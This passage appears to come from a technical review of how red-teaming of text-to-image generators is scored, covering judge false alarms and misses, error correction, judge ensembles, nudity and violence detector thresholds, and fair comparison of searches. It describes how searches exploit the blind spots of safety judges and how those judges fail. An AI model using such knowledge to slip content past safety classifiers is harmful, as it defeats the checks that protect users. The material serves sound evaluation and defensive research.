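They therefore trained another classifier on edge maps. The Canny edge detector marks where the brightness of a photograph changes sharply, which produces something like a line drawing. A classifier given only these lines has to rely mostly on shape. A cat with strange colours or fur keeps its outline, so the search now has to disturb the outline as well, which is harder to do while keeping the cat recognisable.

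Liu and colleagues tested the edge-map classifier with 40 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The share of failures that were real rose from 13 of 40 without the classifier (32.5%, 95% Wilson interval 20% to 48%) to 31 of 40 with it (77.5%, interval 62% to 88%). The improvement is very unlikely to be chance, although its size is uncertain.

The ensemble already included a model built for robustness, but adding one model that used different evidence more than doubled the share of real failures among those the search found. The added model has weaknesses too, because it uses outlines, and a curled-up or half-hidden cat has an unusual outline.

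### When the judge misses more than it invents

In the search over prompts, the judge instead undercounted failures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average failure rate of SAGE's prompts was 45.4% according to the judge and 67.5% according to people.

| Generator | Search | Failure rate according to the judge | Failure rate according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Greedy search | 35.1% | 29.5% |
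| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Greedy search | 27.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 34.2% | 76.4% |

People scored each image against the whole prompt, but the judge checks only part of it. A search over prompts adds verbs, numbers and other objects that the generator can get wrong and the judge doesn't check. A search over seeds adds no words, so the judge has less to miss, and most of its errors are false alarms.

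The greedy search also changed the prompt, but the judge counted more failures for it than people did. This is probably because a single classifier guided the search, so it could collect images which that classifier misclassified. The rest of the ensemble would also have misclassified some of those images.

For the same generator, the judge overstated the greedy search's failure rate by 5.6 points and understated SAGE's by 22.1. SAGE's advantage over the greedy search is 10 points according to the judge and 38 according to people. Each average covers only the successful runs, and the judge and people counted slightly different numbers of runs as successes. The figures may therefore come from slightly different sets of prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

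Liu and colleagues tried to catch some of the misses with a test for symmetry. They had noticed that when the generator misinterpreted a prompt, it often drew the animal's face from straight ahead, which gives a very symmetrical picture. They used the test only as a supplement because symmetry alone would raise false alarms on simple prompts such as "a photo of a cat", for which a symmetrical portrait is a good answer.

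### Rare faults and common false alarms

When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the search doesn't exploit the judge. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 prompts and the generator fails on 1% of them. If the judge flags 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and 5% of the remaining prompts, it correctly flags 90 failures and raises 495 false alarms.

| | Faulty prompts | Flawless prompts | Total |
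|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports a failure | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge passes the prompt | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 reported prompts are really faulty, or 15%. In general, if a share π of the prompts is faulty, the sensitivity is q and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of reported prompts that are faulty = πq / (πq + (1 − π)f)

If a generator were faulty on 20% of the prompts, 82% of the faults reported by the same judge would be real. The judge's reports therefore become less trustworthy as generators improve, as happened with GenEval.

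Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged prompts that are faulty far more than catching the last few failures does. If the judge caught all 100 faulty prompts, the share would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it kept its 90% sensitivity but cut its false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the share would rise to 65%. A tester can try to lower the false-alarm rate by changing the judge's confidence threshold, but the judge would then miss more failures.

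These figures apply when the tester checks every prompt once. A search that follows the judge's score can do worse, because more of the prompts it tries are close to ones the judge gets wrong.

### From wrong images to wrong prompts

A tester usually knows the judge's error rate for single images, but reports failing prompts. The rule for combining images determines how one turns into the other. FailureAtlas makes 25 images and records a failure for an object if at least 6 are wrong. Suppose the generator draws the object correctly every time, and the judge rejects each correct image with a probability of 15%, independently of the others. The expected number of rejections is 3.75. The probability of at least 6 is

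1 − Σ C(25, k) · 0.15ᵏ · 0.85²⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.16, with k running from 0 to 5.

The system would therefore report about 16% of flawless prompts as failures. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would report about 0.04% of them. A roughly fourfold difference in the judge's false-alarm rate on images can thus produce about a 400-fold difference on prompts.

Both rates are close to what Chen and colleagues found when they compared the judge's verdicts with people's, using five images for each of their 758 entities and 437 attributes. Agreement was 96% for entities, and for attributes they report 84% in one place and 86% in another. If all the disagreements were false alarms spread evenly over the images, the judge would rarely fail an object that the generator draws correctly.

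The scoring rule gives some protection against false alarms about attributes. A combination such as "a jumping dog" fails only if at least 11 of 50 answers are wrong, and only 25 of the 50 concern the jumping. With independent false-alarm rates of 4% for the dog and 15% for the jumping, a flawless combination would fail about 0.5% of the time. The 16% would apply if the system scored the attribute alone.

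But agreement doesn't measure the judge's false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct images it rejects. If people accepted only half of the attribute images, a judge with 84% agreement could have rejected 32% of the correct ones, if every disagreement was a false alarm, or none of them, if every disagreement was an incorrect image it accepted.

The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose the judge always misreads 15% of attributes and is right about the rest. Its average error rate is still 15%, but it gets all 25 images wrong for each attribute it misreads. A tester who judges the attributes alone will report all of those as failures. More images won't help, whereas with independent errors, making 100 images and requiring more than 20 to fail would cut the 16% to about 7%.

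Partly systematic errors can cause even more false alarms under this rule. If the judge rejects 30% of the correct images for half of the attributes and none for the other half, the average is again 15%. But each attribute in the first half has an 81% chance of at least 6 rejections in 25 images, so the tester would condemn 40% of all flawless attributes. A tester who knows only the average error rate can't tell this case from the one where 16% are condemned.

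Training experiments also suggest that random errors do less harm than consistent ones. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved image generators with feedback from a multimodal critic, which described each error and rewrote the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they replaced half of the valid critiques with critiques of other images. The score for one existing training method fell only from 30.2 to 27.8. They then told the critic to add warm sunset light to every rewritten prompt. With the same method, almost every image showed a sunset, and the score dropped below the generator's score before this training.

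### Correcting the rate after a search

The Rogan–Gladen correction can recover the true failure rate from a reported one, provided that the judge's error rates are right. Suppose the judge reports failures in 30% of images, catches 90% of real failures and passes 90% of correct images. Then

θ = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

The true rate is 25%, so 250 of 1,000 images would be real failures, and the judge would report 225 of them. It would also report 75 of the 750 correct images, for a total of 300 reports.

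Now suppose a search returns only those 300 images. The judge fails all of them, so the reported rate is 100%, and the formula gives 112.5%. The true rate is 75%, since 225 of the 300 are real failures. The correction doesn't work here because the judge passes 90% of correct images in general but none of the 75 in this set. The search selected those images because the judge had failed them.

A tester can at least see that an impossible figure is wrong. Generating new images from a prompt that the search found can produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable. Suppose the prompt makes the generator draw cats from behind, and the judge rejects 30% of the images even though all of them are correct. Using the judge's usual error rates, the tester estimates a failure rate of 25%, when the true rate is zero. If the tester had measured the judge on pictures of cats from behind, they would have found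 that it passes 70% of correct images instead of the usual 90%, and the formula would have given zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* requires the judge to make each kind of error at the same rate on the images under test as on the calibration set, the images used to measure those rates. The proportion of failures may differ between the two sets, so a tester can calibrate on a set where half the images are bad and then test a generator that rarely fails. But the correct images in both sets must be equally hard for the judge, and a search that follows the judge's score breaks this condition because it tends to pick the hard ones.

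A mismatch in the error rates matters more when the judge is weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the correction divides any mismatch by its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. For a prompt that never causes a failure, a false-alarm rate 10 points higher than expected adds 12.5 points to the corrected failure rate when J is 0.8, and 25 points when J is 0.4. When the study compared two language models on biology questions using the same error rates for both, the corrected estimates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

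*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for chat agents that handle transactions, describes two more ways to misuse the formula. In one batch, people confirmed 23 defects but the judge reported none, so the correction could not give a rate above zero. The other misuse is to measure error rates at one level and apply them at another. In red-teaming, a tester would make this mistake by using error rates for single images to correct the share of failing prompts.

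The correction can work after a search if the tester measures the judge's error rates again on a random sample of new images generated from the prompts the search found. People have to label that sample, and their labels already give an estimate of the failure rate. All the judge can then do is make that estimate more precise by scoring the images that people did not label.

### Adding more judges

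An ensemble is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring the total above 2.6.

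All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a similar test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Both studies used text, so the numbers don't apply directly to images.

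Different image judges can also miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with distortions such as duplicated limbs, and checked whether eight judges gave the clean one a higher score. The best judge was right in 68% of cases, counting a tie as half, and three scored below or barely above chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. When they trained a generator against a detector and a preference model together, it still produced distorted images.

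They did better with a judge aimed at the known weakness. They refined a multimodal model's instructions on about 200 examples until it could pick out distorted images, and it was then right in 80% of the pairs. As with SAGE's edge-map classifier, a model that examined something new helped more than the existing judges. But the tester has to know about the weakness first, and usually learns about it by looking at the images.

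Another option is to have the judge compare two outputs instead of scoring one. Samvelyan says this change solved the problem in Rainbow Teaming, and that the comparison was harder to exploit. An image search could show the judge a picture from the new prompt beside one from the plain prompt. The evidence is one researcher's account of a text search, so a tester would still have to check that the method works on images.

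### A judge kept out of the search

Another remedy is to guide the search with one judge and score the results with another. The second judge's verdicts don't affect the search, so the search can't directly exploit that judge's errors.

In the example with 10,000 prompts, the first judge reported 90 real failures and 495 false alarms. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates, makes its errors independently, and checks those 585 prompts. It confirms 81 of the real failures and about 25 of the false alarms, so the share of reported failures that are real rises from 15% to 77%. If it instead repeats half of the false alarms, about 248 remain and the share is only 25%. In both cases, the second judge rejects 9 real failures.

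A judge from another developer is a sensible choice, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were still correlated between different models, at 0.24 on average, though less than between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39).

Li and colleagues, who ran the sunset experiment, used this kind of check on recent generators. Their critic and main judge both came from the Qwen3-VL family, so they added InternVL3.5, a multimodal model from another family, and a detector-based benchmark. Training with their method raised Qwen-Image-2512's score from 33.9 to 45.3 with the main judge and from 50.4 to 59.2 with InternVL3.5. The gain with InternVL3.5 makes it less likely that the generator had merely learned to produce images that Qwen models score highly.

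The second judge's questions must also cover the fault. The main judge in that study checked only for what the prompt had requested, so it did not penalise the sunsets. A second model with the same list of questions would have missed them too.

High agreement between the two judges is weak evidence after a search, because both will call most of the selected images failures and so will often agree by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses a panel of three judges to confirm failures in language models, reports that raw agreement can be high while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is close to zero. The tester also has to wait until the search is finished before using the second judge, because a judge whose verdicts help to choose between versions of the search is no longer independent of it.

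### What people need to check

Only a reference label can show whether a particular failure came from the generator or the judge. Liu and colleagues used scores from annotators drawn from a group of seven graduate students at three institutions. Without those scores, the standard attack would have appeared to succeed in nearly two thirds of its runs.

It helps to ask people both whether the object is in each image and whether the image matches the whole prompt. The first question checks the judge on the task it was given, and the second measures the generator. Liu and colleagues asked only about the whole prompt, so the 22-point gap in the prompt search combines the judge's mistakes with mismatches it wasn't checking for. People should also see some images that the judge passed, mixed in with the failures and shown without the judge's verdicts, so that they don't expect every image to be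 bad.

A sample is enough to estimate how many of the reported failures are real. If a tester draws 100 of the 585 reported prompts at random and people confirm 15, the 95% interval for the share of real failures is 9% to 23%. That is enough to show that most of the reported failures aren't real, but it doesn't identify the real ones among the other 485 prompts. People have to check each failure that someone wants to publish or repair.

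Misses are harder to measure because only 10 of the 9,415 prompts the judge passed were faulty. A random sample of 100 of those prompts would contain none of the 10 about 90% of the time. The tester can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from prompts that only just passed and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Even that will rarely find a picture like Stable Diffusion 2.1's drawing of a cat and a flower, which passes by a wide margin because it contains a cat.

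## How is success scored when the failure is unsafe content?

A search for unsafe content succeeds when something harmful appears in the picture. If the detector mistakes harmless images for nudity, it counts failures that never happened. Raising the detector's confidence threshold therefore lowers the reported success rate. It has the opposite effect when the failure is a missing object, such as a cat that the prompt asked for.

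Unsafe content is also harder to define. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, argue that people's values and experiences shape what they consider safe, so no single definition can fit everyone. A tester still has to use one, often the one built into the judge. Under some published scoring rules, a picture of a man sitting barefoot on a sofa with a cat on his lap counts as unsafe, though few people would object to it.

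### The common judges

NudeNet, an open-source program for finding nudity, comes in two forms. The classifier gives the whole image one score. The detector draws boxes around body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score, so the tester has to decide which labels count. *AEGIS* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and the belly, if the confidence is above 0.5, so the barefoot man would count as a successful attack. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the same nine with a threshold of 0.6, while *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) counts only genitalia, breasts and buttocks.

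Q16 covers inappropriate content more broadly, including violence. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that Q16 computes the image's CLIP embedding and matches it against a fixed set of stored embeddings, one of which stands for "safe". If the image matches any of the others, Q16 labels it unsafe but doesn't specify what is wrong with it.

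The Stable Diffusion safety filter also uses CLIP. It flags an image whose embedding is close to any of 17 fixed concepts. The ones that Quaye and colleagues list are all sexual.

A multimodal language model can judge images against a written policy. The tester describes what is forbidden, and the model returns a verdict, often with a score and a category. To change the definition, the tester only has to edit the text, although the model may not apply it as intended.

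Some testers combine judges. Both *SHIFT* and *Beyond the Safety Tax* count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. This catches more kinds of harm but also includes both judges' false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images, independently of the other, together they would flag almost 10%.

### How far the judges diverge

Quaye and colleagues used three of these judges to score images that older generators, such as DALL·E 2 and SDXL, made from four sets of prompts. People wrote one set, and language models wrote the others from example prompts, general strategies, or both. The table shows the share of images each judge flagged.

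| Prompts | NudeNet | Q16 | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| From examples only | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| From strategies only | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| From both | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The third set scores as the most successful under NudeNet but the least successful under the safety filter. At least 97% of the images that NudeNet flagged in that set must have passed the filter. Quaye and colleagues suggest that these prompts may be narrowly tuned to sexual content. That can't be the whole explanation, because the safety filter also targets sexual content and it flagged almost nothing. NudeNet may have flagged bare skin that the filter doesn't flag, or the filter may have missed real nudity, and telling which would require human labels.

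In the fourth set, NudeNet flagged 36% of the images from prompts meant to produce sexual content and 31% of those from prompts meant to expose bias. The safety filter flagged slightly more of the bias images than of the sexual ones. Neither judge can detect stereotypes, so a "success" on a bias prompt probably means that the judge detected something else in the image.

### The same judges against human labels

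In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had people sort about 1,300 images into three groups (harmless or weak, borderline, and explicit) and counted only the explicit ones as violations. Their nudity set for DALL·E 3, a 2023 model, has 189 images, 53 of them violations. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for each judge.

| Judge | Images flagged | Real violations among them | Violations missed |
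|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 49 |
| Safety filter | 10 | 6 | 47 |
| Q16 | About 111 | 30 | 23 |
| InternVL2, a multimodal model | About 120 | 42 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 55 | 37 | 16 |

On the same images, NudeNet would give a rate of 3% and InternVL2 a rate of 63%, while the true rate is 28%. Gemini gives 29%, but only because its 18 false alarms nearly cancel out its 16 misses.

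NudeNet gave the highest rate on three of Quaye and colleagues' four prompt sets and the lowest rate here, so a tester can't assume it is generally strict or lenient. But it seems to do badly on recent, well-guarded generators. It caught 5 of 21 violations from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, while Gemini caught 15, and 1 of 22 from Google's Nano Banana 2, while Gemini caught 20. Both generators were released in 2026.

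The comparison probably makes Gemini look better than it is. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised its criteria after looking at its mistakes in pilot runs. They also used its scores to choose which images people would label in the main nudity set, and took extra images with high scores, so violations that Gemini scored low are likely to be under-represented.

Several red-teaming studies rely on Q16 to detect violence, but there it has a different problem, which is that it flags too many harmless images. Among 79 GPT-Image-2 pictures from tests for graphic violence, it caught all 20 violations but also flagged about 51 of the 59 harmless images. Many of these were presumably near misses, since they came from attempts to produce violence. Q16 would flag fewer ordinary photographs, but a search for failures produces near misses like these.

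People also agree less about violence than about nudity. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate on DALL·E 3 images, and 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity across the generators tested. One difficulty was deciding whether a red liquid was blood. The annotators had no detailed rules or examples, while Gemini had detailed criteria, so some of Gemini's apparent errors may come from using a different definition.

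For categories with too many flagged images to check, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the success rate based on the judge's labels by the judge's precision. This lowered Nano Banana 2's rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. The adjustment is rough because it corrects for false alarms but not misses, and because it applies a precision measured on single images to prompts that count as successes if any of three images is flagged.

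### Success by category of harm

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* reports success rates for 11 categories of harm, each scored by three judges. Two of the judges, Gemma and LLaVA Guard, are multimodal models with written policies, and the third, SafeSearch, is Google's commercial image-moderation service. The percentages below are the success rates of the study's own search on the Stable Diffusion API for six of the categories.

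| Category | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.0 | 66.0 | 0.3 |
| Self-harm | 57.1 | 28.0 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 48.0 | 39.0 | 1.7 |
| Political content | 47.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Public health | 31.0 | 35.0 | 3.2 |
| Sexual content | 15.5 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 50.5 | 38.0 | 1.2 |

Hate has the highest rate under both Gemma and LLaVA Guard, while public health has the highest under SafeSearch. The two multimodal models differ more on other categories, such as self-harm, which has the fourth-highest rate of the 11 under Gemma and the second-lowest under LLaVA Guard. SafeSearch mainly covers adult and violent content, which explains its low rates for hate and politics but not its 1.7% rate for violence, compared with 48% under Gemma.

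Gemma both guided the search and judged its results, but the averages show little sign that this inflated its verdicts. Gemma's figure is about a third higher than LLaVA Guard's both for this search and for ART, a rival method that the researchers ran with ART's own models.

What the figures mean depends partly on the written policies. The political category lists elections, voting and protests as examples, and the public-health category lists vaccination, so a pleasant picture of a polling station could count as a successful attack. Some developers restrict such pictures, but a reader who sees only the average of 50.5% would probably imagine worse ones.

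Three annotators also judged a sample of the results. For the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the success rate was 2% if all three had to agree, 11% by majority vote and 37% if one was enough. The automatic rates were 58.7% with Gemma, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard and 1.2% with SafeSearch. These figures are not directly comparable, because the annotators judged single images, while the automatic rule counts a success if any of three images is judged unsafe. But even if each image independently had an 11% chance of being judged unsafe, the success rate for three images would be only about 30%, roughly half the rate with Gemma.

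Cao and colleagues use a separate detector for each category, including NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for violence, a skin-colour classifier for discrimination and a celebrity classifier for politicians. This avoids using a nudity detector to score violence. But one category may then have a higher success rate than another because its detector is more sensitive.

### Where to set the nudity threshold

Testers who use NudeNet set different thresholds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, labelled an image unsafe if its NudeNet score was above 0.45. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* found many false alarms at 0.5 and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.8 for its reported results. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also chose 0.8 to offset false alarms. An image that scored 0.6 would count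 as a success under the first threshold but not under the other two.

One study raised the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, but it also counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet's detector finds an exposed body part. Its test is therefore less strict than the 0.8 threshold suggests, because raising the threshold can't remove a false alarm that the detector also raises.

A judge's published accuracy does not reliably predict how it will perform in another test. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured an F1 of 76.68% for ShieldGemma-2, Google's image-safety model, on the sexual images in a benchmark called UnsafeBench. ShieldGemma-2's developers had reported 64.2%. *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images could explain the gap.

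Testers sometimes defend a judge by showing that another judge agrees with it. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the violence scores from GPT-4o and Q16 had a correlation of 0.943 across models and settings. This is good evidence that the two would rank those settings similarly, but weak evidence for the success rate itself, because two judges can correlate perfectly while one flags twice as many images as the other.

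### When a search can use a lower threshold

The study that reports its results at a threshold of 0.8 uses 0.6 to decide which prompts to keep as examples for later attempts. The lower threshold can be sound during the search, where a false alarm wastes some images but a miss discards a prompt that might have led to a real failure. A stricter threshold makes sense for the results because a false alarm there becomes a false finding.

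The tester has to set the stricter threshold before seeing the results and apply it to every method compared. Successes that meet only the lower threshold must not count toward the reported rate.

Raising a detector's threshold removes doubtful images but not harmless ones that it scores highly. If NudeNet gives a harmless picture of bare shoulders a score of 0.9, it passes at both 0.6 and 0.8, and a search guided by the score may produce more like it. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoid this in their main nudity results by using a Gemini score of 0.7 to guide the search and having people confirm the successes. In the later stage of their test of GPT-Image-2, 5.06% of prompts passed the automatic threshold and people confirmed 3.27%.

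A higher threshold also misses more real violations. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, moving Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 raised precision from 38% to 55% but lowered recall from 75% to 55%.

### One success in 30 tries

False alarms matter far more when one flagged image is enough. Suppose a generator never produces anything unsafe, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its images. The success rate per image is 2%. If a prompt gets 30 tries and any flagged image counts, the any-of-k formula gives

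1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

so 45% of prompts succeed on a model that never fails. With three tries, the figure would be 6%. Fewer prompts would count if the false alarms all came from a few that always produced bare feet.

False alarms may have inflated the success rate when Kharlapenko and colleagues reran Cao and colleagues' method on DALL·E 3, with 33 prompts and 30 tries for each. Scored with NudeNet, 17 of the 33 prompts (52%) succeeded at least once. When they rescored the run with Gemini, 3 of the 990 tries (0.3%) succeeded. A false-alarm rate of about 2.4% per try would be enough to produce NudeNet's result with no real violations.

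The drop from 52% to 0.3% overstates the difference between the judges, because the first rate is per prompt and the second is per try. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so Gemini's success rate per prompt could have been as high as 9%. Changing the judge accounts only for the fall from 52% to that per-prompt rate.

To keep false successes below 5% with 30 tries, the judge can wrongly flag at most about 0.17% of harmless images. Showing that a judge is that accurate would take about 1,750 harmless images without one false alarm. Having people check the images the judge flags is much easier. With a 2% false-alarm rate, they would have to check about 20 wrongly flagged images out of 990 harmless ones.

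### Categories and labels for checking a judge

*T2ISafety* (2025) gives testers a more detailed definition of harm by dividing risks into 12 tasks and 44 categories, which cover fairness and privacy as well as toxic content. The benchmark has about 70,000 prompts and 68,000 hand-labelled images, according to its abstract. The researchers used this data to train a judge called ImageGuard, which they say detects risks that large commercial models miss.

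A tester can also use the hand-labelled images to check other judges, such as NudeNet, Q16 or a multimodal model, and measure false alarms and misses for each category of harm instead of assuming that one error rate applies to all of them. The tester still needs some labelled images from the generator under test, because a judge may make different mistakes on newer images.

Labels can also leave out the hardest cases. SMID, one of the outside collections used to test ImageGuard, consists of photographs with moral ratings. Photographs rated below 2.5 count as unsafe and those above 3.5 as safe, so the ones in between have no label. A judge could do well on this test and still be unreliable on borderline pictures.

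*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,432 prompts, labels them using 6 main categories and 14 subcategories, and records the specific reason each one is risky. Its judge is a multimodal model aligned with these annotations. The study's earlier version (2025) reports that the judge significantly outperforms existing detectors.

A reason gives the judge something more specific to check than a broad category such as "violence". It could also make the judge more likely to find what the reason describes, just as a model given the prompt is more likely to rate a picture as matching it. A tester can measure this effect by pairing harmless images with reasons from risky prompts and counting how many images the judge flags.

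## How should searches and generators be compared?

The developer of a new search can use success rates to check whether it finds more failures than older ones, provided they all run on the same generator. Success rates can also help someone choosing between generators see which one fails more, if all of them are tested in the same way. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE and a simpler greedy search on two generators, so their results allow both comparisons. The table shows the share of runs that found a failing prompt, as judged by people.

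| Search | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | DeepFloyd (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| SAGE | 59.8% | 52.1% |

Each column of the table compares the searches on one generator, and each row compares the generators under one search. Figures taken from two papers often differ in both search and generator. For example, comparing SAGE's 52.1% on DeepFloyd with the greedy search's 6.4% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would suggest that DeepFloyd is eight times as fragile, although DeepFloyd did better under both searches.

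A powerful search can also be a poor way to compare generators. Kaur points out that a method gives no evidence about safety if it succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe generators. Suppose a search succeeds in 90% of runs on unsafe generators and 10% on safe ones. One unsuccessful run then multiplies the odds that the generator is safe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful runs in a row multiply the odds by less than eight.

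### Why the better generator has more error slices

FailureAtlas found 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo (2023), even though SDXL Turbo is the stronger generator. The counts by layer explain why it found more in SDXL Turbo.

| Prompt contains | SD 1.5: tested | SD 1.5: failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | SDXL Turbo: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object alone | 758 | 162 (21.3%) | 758 | 91 (12.0%) |
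| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84.1%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72.0%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44.0%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37.3%) |

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing generators by their total number of error slices. When a combination fails, the search skips every larger combination that contains it. SDXL Turbo passed 42,059 combinations with one attribute and Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed 21,398, so the search had far more left to test on SDXL Turbo. Three quarters of SDXL Turbo's error slices come from the last layer. A generator that could draw nothing would have only 758 error slices, because the search would stop after the first layer.

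The first-layer figures are comparable because both generators were tested on the same 758 objects before any pruning, with the same judge and threshold. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 13 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. This difference applies only to plain requests for one object.

The percentages in the deeper layers also favour SDXL Turbo, but they cover different combinations for each generator. By the last layer, pruning has removed most of the combinations that Stable Diffusion 1.5 handles badly, so its fall from 84.1% to 44.0% does not mean that it handles two attributes better than one.

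Counting passes instead of failures avoids some of these problems. With two attributes, SDXL Turbo passed 557,747 combinations and Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed 170,043. Both counts come from the same vocabulary, so they are comparable if the skipped combinations would have failed. Even if 2% of the skipped combinations would have passed on each generator, SDXL Turbo would still have more than twice as many passes.

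### A fair race between searches

For searches, a useful measure is yield, the number of failures found for a given amount of testing. FailureAtlas's predictor found 10,000 error slices among two-attribute combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in about 12,500 tests. At the layer's average density of 44%, a random order would have needed

10,000 / 0.44 ≈ 22,700 tests.

The predictor therefore saved about 10,200 tests, or 255,000 images. It found 50,000 slices in about 65,000 tests, whereas a random order would have needed about 114,000. Only 35% of the remaining 239,000 tests found a slice, because the predictor had already moved the likeliest failures to the front. The size of the advantage depends on where the comparison stops, so a tester should plot failures against budget rather than pick one point.

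The budget should include everything a search needs. FailureAtlas used about 3.4 million images on its first two layers before it could test any two-attribute combinations. It found error slices in those layers too, but a rival that started with two attributes would not have needed those images. Judge calls need a separate limit because some judges use dozens per image. The budget should also count the extra computation for gradients and calls to a language model that writes prompts.

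*VLTest* (2026), which looks for failures in models that answer questions about pictures, allows 1,000 calls to the model under test and logs every one. Its random baselines use the same tools for altering pictures and questions as the full system, but combine the results at random. If the full system does better, the tools alone can't be the reason. Its developers set the judge's thresholds on pilot examples, which they left out of the results.

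Every search also needs the same success rule. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two attacks on the language model Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring attack was judged on the best of 392 answers per request, while the other had only one answer. The lower-scoring attack had already produced 500 versions of each request, so a fairer test would have scored it on 392 of them.

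Random search is the minimum baseline, and a greedy search is a harder one to beat. The gap between them can be large. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, makes large errors. Each search method could test 64 of the same 12,016 situations per run and ran 64 times from matched starting points. Random search found a large enough error in 7 runs, a standard statistical search in 26, and their new method in 35.

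The new method clearly beat random search, but its lead over the statistical search could have been chance (p = 0.061), so Shi and colleagues treat that difference as descriptive. The result would have looked much more impressive if random search had been the only baseline, and the methods could easily have ranked differently if each had been run only once.

A count of failures also doesn't measure their variety. One search could find a thousand prompts for which a generator fails to show the same animal jumping, while another could find a hundred unrelated faults. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* reports variety and quality separately. The paper's system, MultiMon, found 14 kinds of failure when it used GPT-4 to describe them, compared with 11 for Claude 1.3 and 8 for GPT-3.5, all models from 2022 or 2023. But Claude did slightly better than GPT-4 on quality.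 On the kinds of failure that all three models found, Claude's descriptions led to successful new examples 83.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4's.

### Whose prompts should the generators face?

The easiest way to compare generators is to find prompts that make one fail and run them on the others. For a closed generator, this is also the only way to use prompts from a gradient search. This method estimates how many of the first generator's failures the others share, and it favours every generator except the first. Failures carry over to some extent. For example, failures that MultiMon found with CLIP carried over to DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3.

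SAGE's results suggest how large the bias can be. Across the five types of failure compared earlier, Stable Diffusion 2.1's failure rate averaged 42 percentage points higher than DeepFloyd's on prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was apparently known to get wrong. The gap was only 7 points when each generator had its own search, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the same bias in language models. They removed the questions that were easy to answer from one model's internal representations, and repeated this with 18 models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on which model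 was used as the filter, and a model did much worse on questions selected with its own base model. The filtering also kept too many questions on which people disagreed.

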